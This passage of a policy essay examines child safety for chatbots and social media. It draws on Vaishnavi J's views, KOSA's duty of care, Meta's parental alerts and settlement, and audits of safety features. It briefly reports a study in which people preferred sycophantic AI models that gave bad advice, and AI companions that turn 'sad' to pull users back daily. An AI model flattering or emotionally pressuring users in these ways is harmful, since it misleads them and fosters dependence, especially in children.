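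She expected two main changes. Most companies, especially smaller ones, would need to find experts in addiction or mental health, because they had none. They would also have to consider safety during road mapping, when a company decides what to build over the next quarter or year. For the homework chatbot, somebody would have to raise the dieting question before the company agreed to build the product, rather than in a legal review just before launch. Companies that already followed European rules would have less to change.

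She took no public position on KOSPA. She later told FOSI that policymakers should focus less on banning technologies outright and more on encouraging guardrails within industry, a view consistent with either supporting or opposing a legal duty.

KOSPA died in the House, and its successors have split Congress over the same provision, the duty of care. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reports that the House passed its package 267 to 117 in June 2026, with a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) that has no such duty. On August 5, a Senate committee unanimously approved a version that keeps it. Cooley (2026), a law firm, notes that the Senate's duty covers eating disorders and "compulsive usage", while the House bill requires reasonable policies and practices. Lawmakers had not reached a consensus by October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks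 to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) reports that senators have attached a different child-safety bill to the annual defence bill, to make it easier for victims of sexual exploitation to sue platforms.

Even the Senate's KOSA might not cover the homework chatbot. CT Mirror's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) lists social media, online video games, messaging and video streaming as the services that would have to comply. The Senate committee also advanced separate bills on chatbots, young people's privacy when using AI, and AI toys.

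A duty of care would also be harder to apply to a chatbot. Opponents in the House fear that it would lead to censorship, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who co-wrote KOSA, replies that the bill is about design and is "content neutral". The distinction between design and content is fairly clear for autoplay or infinite scroll. But a chatbot's answer about dieting is both product behaviour and health content, and it's hard to regulate one without the other.

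A deeper objection to duties of care also applies to her own approach. In May 2024 she borrowed the phrase "techno-legal solutionism" from the researcher danah boyd to criticise people who blame technology for the mental health crisis and want to ban it. But *Techno-legal Solutionism* (2024), a paper on KOSA, applies the phrase to the duty of care itself. It objects to the assumption that companies could remedy complex problems like mental distress and bullying by designing their products better. The dieting example partly supports this objection, since no response from a chatbot will remove a 14-year-old's reasons for wanting to starve herself. The chatbot still shouldn't give her a diet plan, and a company can be responsible for its product's answers without being responsible for her recovery.

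### What parents get to see

Meta has recently put some of this into practice. Its Meta AI chatbot already directed teenagers who seemed to be thinking about suicide or self-harm to crisis helplines and encouraged them to contact a trusted adult. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* that in July 2026 the company also began alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. The alerts include links to support resources. They launched in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, with other countries due to follow by the end of the year.

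In October, Meta extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, explains that parents can see the topics their teenager has asked about in the past seven days, but not the conversations. Teenagers get a 13+ setting by default, and parents can change it to a stricter one called Limited Content.

Vaishnavi J does not appear to have commented publicly on these tools. The default setting and the helplines fit her advice well because they don't require parents to do anything. The alerts and topic lists reach only families that have turned on supervision, so they can only supplement a baseline of safety.

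Unlike the nudges she recommended to FOSI, in which a chatbot suggests talking to a parent, the alerts don't let the teenager decide whether to involve one. That is easier to justify when a life may be at risk than when a teenager asks an awkward question about health. But Meta said it would err on the side of caution at first, which means more false alarms, and each one reveals something about a private conversation to a parent. If the teenager is distressed about what happens at home, an alert could make things worse.

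The topic lists are less intrusive than transcripts, and Vaishnavi J too prefers to use the less revealing information first. How much privacy the lists leave depends on how specific they are. A parent learns almost nothing from "health" but may learn from "fasting" or "sexuality" exactly what their child wasn't ready to discuss. She tells parents that the best parental control is "a curious connected parent" who talks to children about the internet without suspicion. A parent could use a list of topics to start that kind of conversation or to interrogate the child.

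Some lawmakers want to make parental controls compulsory. The CHATBOT Act, one of the bills the Senate committee approved in August, would regulate teenagers' access to AI partly through their parents. Mullin (2026) objects on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, that the bill would impose a single approach on very different families.

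Meta's alerts cover suicide and self-harm, so the 14-year-old who asks about eating very little might not trigger one. Her parents could still see the topic if they have turned on supervision. If she knows that, she may take the question to another chatbot, which may not give her a helpline either.

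## Applying social media's lessons to generative AI

Meta let parents supervise teenagers' use of Instagram before it let them supervise teenagers' use of its chatbot. Vaishnavi J has drawn several lessons from the years when social media companies were slowly learning how to protect young users. She has explained only some of what those lessons mean for chatbots, so most of the AI examples here are not hers.

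### Change the product before adding parental controls

Vaishnavi J complains that social media platforms introduced parental controls before they changed harmful recommendations. A chatbot company could avoid this by first deciding how its product treats a 13-year-old whose parents never open the settings, and then building a dashboard for parents.

Social media companies' announcements partly support her account. *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) lists 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017. The study came from a research centre run by the London School of Economics (LSE) and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation. Changes to recommendation systems came mostly in 2022 and 2023, which fits her chronology. But 63 of the 128 changes were protections by default and only 37 were tools such as parental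 controls, so the companies weren't relying mainly on parents.

They have since moved in that direction. According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), a follow-up study covering 2024 to 2026 found that tools were the largest category of change at the same four companies. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that these companies had already built their main defaults and were turning to measures that are "easier to announce and harder to verify". Smaller platforms and AI services were still mostly adding defaults, but many of these were age checks, which are useful only if the company then treats children differently.

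### Harms that adults misjudge

Vys worked with researchers on how young people perceive violent threats online. Vaishnavi J said on Pondering AI that young people who had spent years in games or voice chats were so used to threats that neither the sender nor the recipient took them seriously. They were hurt much more when someone posted a photo of four people and tagged only three. Platforms punished the threat severely but had no rule about the photo. She acknowledged that such a rule would be hard to write and wasn't suggesting that platforms go easier on threats. She didn't say how many young people took part or how the researchers measured the harm.

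Companies do seem to have neglected this kind of harm. Only four of the changes Wood counted mainly addressed conduct, meaning how users treat each other, while 56 addressed harmful content.

An adult testing an AI companion would probably look for sex, violence and self-harm. A teenager might be hurt more when the companion forgets something she confided or when an update changes its personality, and the company would have to ask teenagers to find that out.

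Their answers can reveal harms that adults have overlooked, but a harm they don't mention may still matter, because children may enjoy something that is bad for them. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* that found people preferred sycophantic AI models, which flatter and agree with them, even when the models gave bad advice. A survey that asked teenagers what had upset them would miss this kind of harm.

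### Ask young people before the roadmap is set

Vaishnavi J told Navaroli that product teams typically think of consulting young people when the work is 50% or 60% done. They listen to a youth council, thank its members and give them free merchandise. She wants companies to hold these sessions before they decide what to build, and then to schedule "circuit breakers", or pauses for testing early ideas on the council. She also wants teams to return to the council when a feature improves privacy but makes young people less safe.

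A company planning to show parents the topics of their teenager's chats could use a circuit breaker to ask how specific those topics can be before teenagers stop asking sensitive questions. This would be much harder to find out after launch, because the teenagers who minded most might already have left.

Young people can describe a problem without knowing what a company could build to solve it. Instagram learned from teenagers that when they were bullied, they often didn't want to cut the other person off completely. A better block button, the obvious response to bullying, wouldn't have met that need, so Instagram built Restrict, which limits the other person's contact with them without ending the connection. Vaishnavi J thinks someone has to translate between what teenagers want and what engineers can make. She suggests that a company's safety staff or independent consultants such as Vys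 could do this.

A teenager who feels too attached to an AI companion may likewise not want to delete it. The company could offer a way to step back, with fewer messages and shorter conversations. Ambrose warns that some companions instead become "sad" or distant when a user doesn't log in every day.

Vaishnavi J gave no evidence that Restrict reduced bullying, and a youth council can't show that it did. Its members may also be unusually confident or interested in technology. She seems aware that council members may be unrepresentative, since she said that if she could regulate youth safety in the US, she would start by convening representative samples of young people from across the country.

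### The expertise gap

Vaishnavi J thinks regulation suffers from an "asymmetry of expertise". Most people who know how to build these products work in private companies, not in the governments and civil society groups that are supposed to keep those companies in check. As a result, she argues, regulators don't know the full range of possible solutions. Smaller companies have the same problem when they can't afford a safety specialist. She thinks AI is widening this gap in expertise.

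Outsiders lack information as well as expertise. Even when Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the UK's data protection regulator, asked 50 companies what they had changed for children, only eight replied, with limited information. For the follow-up, only five replied, and several large platforms said they didn't have the resources, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children’s digital lives* (2026).

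Vaishnavi J wants outsiders to do their own research without waiting for companies to share data, partly because the law prevents companies from sharing some of it. She recommends independent surveys of young people and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a product behave in ways it shouldn't), neither of which requires company data. Red teaming is particularly suited to chatbots because a tester needs little more than an account and a set of questions, whereas harm on social media may depend on a stranger's message or weeks of recommendations.

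But red teaming can show only that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice, not how many children receive it. A tester also can't easily reproduce six months of a lonely teenager's conversations. Posos Devrani argues that large-scale testing of whether protections work will require mandatory access to company data, building on a system the EU already has for very large platforms and search engines. Vaishnavi J is right that outsiders can learn a lot without the companies, but they will need the companies' records to learn how common a harm is.

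### Lawsuits and the Meta settlement

Vaishnavi J judges lawsuits by the product changes they secure. She complained to Navaroli in September 2025 that the press focuses much more on embarrassing documents than on remedies. A fine is "a drop in the bucket" for a large company and could put a startup out of business. She sees little value in a lawsuit that produces only a fine and a promise to follow best practices.

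Eleven months later, Meta agreed to a settlement that is a good test of this view. A coalition of 51 attorneys general announced it on August 26, 2026, eight days into a federal trial over claims that Meta designed Instagram and Facebook to drive compulsive use by children. The judge signed the consent judgment the same day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The main terms below come from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The right-hand column is an assessment of what each term would achieve in a chatbot.

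| Required on Instagram and Facebook | Likely value in a chatbot |
|---|---|
| A two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6am for under-18s, which only a parent can lift | Could reduce heavy use of companions, but a harmful answer can come in the first minute |
| No notifications to under-18s overnight or during school hours, by default | Useful for companions that message the user first |
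| No like counts or cosmetic surgery filters for under-18s | Very little, since a private chat has no audience |
| An option for under-18s to have a feed that isn't personalised | The nearest equivalent is turning off the chatbot's memory |
| A response to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours | Too slow for a child in crisis |
| An independent auditor with wide access to company information | High, because an auditor could see how often failures happen |

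The settlement is good by her standard. It changes the product, mostly through defaults, and provides for someone to check that Meta complies. It also cut short a trial in which Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, so the states gave up some likely publicity in exchange for remedies.

Her remark about fines also holds up. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, and PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* puts its 2025 revenue at $201 billion. The payments would average about three days of revenue a year. Florida's attorney general, whose state stayed out of the settlement, called the sum "peanuts", according to KTVU's *See list*.

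But the threat of a much larger penalty probably helped secure the product changes. KTVU reports that Meta could have owed up to $1.4 trillion if it had lost. Vaishnavi J treats fines as a poor substitute for remedies, but fear of an enormous fine may lead a company to accept strong remedies.

Litigation is also slow. The states sued in 2023, and Meta has another six months to introduce the new features. Changes to how it verifies ages could take up to a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Here’s what is changing for teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). A chatbot company might replace its model several times during a case like this. The settlement also leaves thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts unresolved, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

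### When the product writes the reply

On social media, a harmful message usually comes from another person, and the company decides whether to leave it up, hide it or remove it. Vaishnavi J describes chatbot conversations as "user-to-system interactions". The company's own product writes the harmful reply, so the company can't blame another user for it. The company also has more control over the chatbot's replies than over users' posts, because it can have the chatbot give a safer response so that the child never sees the harmful one.

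Some of the methods that work on social media are less useful for generative AI. A company can't look at how a stranger came to contact a child when the child is talking to an AI. Reporting tools depend on a child recognising that something is wrong, and a child who is attached to an AI companion may be especially unlikely to report it.

The distinction is less clear when users create characters for other people to talk to, as they do on Character.AI. A user may have written the instructions that led to a harmful reply, but the company's model still produces the reply, and the company can stop it.

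The same distinction can leave a chatbot outside laws written for social media. Posos Devrani cites a legal analysis by Lorna Woods suggesting that the UK's Online Safety Act may not cover some standalone chatbots, because they are neither user-to-user services nor search engines. The follow-up to Wood's study did not establish why AI companies had recently made safety changes, but suggested that US state legislation and lawsuits over child suicides may have contributed. Lawsuits may therefore matter more for chatbots than they did for social media, at least until legislation covers them more fully.

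### Did social media's protections work?

In late 2024, Vaishnavi J said that child safety on social media had improved more in the previous five years than in the 20 years before that. If this was wrong, AI companies have less reason to copy social media.

Wood's figures support a recent acceleration. Of the 63 default protections, the four companies announced only 12 before 2021 and 25 in 2021 alone, the year the UK's Children's Code took effect. They included private accounts for younger teenagers and limits on targeted advertising. The timing suggests that the companies needed a push from regulators. But the list starts in 2017, so it leaves out the previous 20 years, and Wood counted announcements without testing whether the changes worked. 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* concludes from the follow-up that children's safety "has not yet significantly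 improved".

Researchers at New York University and Northeastern University tested the protections from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* They set up fake teenage and adult accounts on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and tried 86 advertised safety features. A feature passed only if it worked as the company described and a child could realistically use it, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*.

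Only 35 features passed. Northeastern Global News' *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* breaks down the other 51:

| Result | Features |
|---|---|
| Missing, or impossible to trigger | 9 |
| Broken or very easy to get around | 34 (12 of them also hard to find or set up) |
| Working, but too hard to find or set up | 8 |

The researchers found that every safeguard against bullying and similar conduct failed on all four platforms. Instagram's prompt to reconsider a cruel comment didn't appear when one test account plainly bullied another. Only a third of the tools meant to curb compulsive use passed. TikTok suggested "how to pretend to eat your food" to a teenage account that had searched for eating disorder content.

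TikTok replied that its internal review had confirmed its features were working. YouTube cited 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts as saying the tools gave them confidence, but parents' confidence isn't evidence that the tools work. An earlier test of Instagram by child-safety groups found only eight of 47 features completely effective, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah (2025). Meta called that study misleading.

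The audit gives every feature equal weight, although making accounts private by default may protect more children than ten minor tools. It also has no earlier results for comparison, so Vaishnavi J could still be right that protections far exceed the old ones, which were very limited. But she was talking about the protections in place, and many of those don't protect anyone. Companies also can't blame unusually determined hackers, as she did when defending age checks, because a child could get past many of the filters by misspelling a blocked word, even by accident.

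Some protections worked well. Instagram makes new teenage accounts private automatically, and TikTok's version for under-13s doesn't let them comment or send messages. Laura Edelson, who led the Northeastern research, concluded that safe defaults work, and that removing a risky service completely, rather than restricting it, works well for the youngest users. An AI company could similarly leave romantic roleplay out of a child's version instead of relying on a filter to catch every bad reply. This supports Vaishnavi J's preference for design, although removing a feature is also a small ban.

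### Do chatbot bills copy failed measures?

Ambrose complains that chatbot bills copy failed social media measures, including time limits and warning labels as well as age checks and bans. Children can dodge time limits by opening new accounts. Many bills also fail to distinguish AI companions from general-purpose chatbots, so a rule meant to prevent emotional dependence could also cover a shop's customer service bot.

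Vaishnavi J also objects to warning labels. She said on Pondering AI that they leave the responsibility with consumers and give companies no real incentive to change their designs. Ambrose puts notices that a chatbot isn't human in the same category, but Vaishnavi J considers those notices a baseline. Her objection to labels still applies to them if a company adds them and changes nothing else.

An age check that some children evade may still protect others, which weakens the case against age checks. Ambrose also praises OpenAI's age prediction as something the industry should build on, so the objection is mainly to laws that would require everyone to prove their age.

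Ambrose would instead have parents set a "child flag" on a device, which apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check. The flag resembles the device-level signals that Vaishnavi J likes, and it spares adults from showing identity documents. But it is optional, so it protects only children whose parents turn it on. Ambrose also relies on parental controls for many other risks. These have been tried on social media too, and Wood found evidence that few parents use them and that they don't work very well.

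Ambrose does support some rules designed for chatbots. California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The count won't show whether the referrals helped, but it's more information than Wood could get from most of the companies he wrote to.
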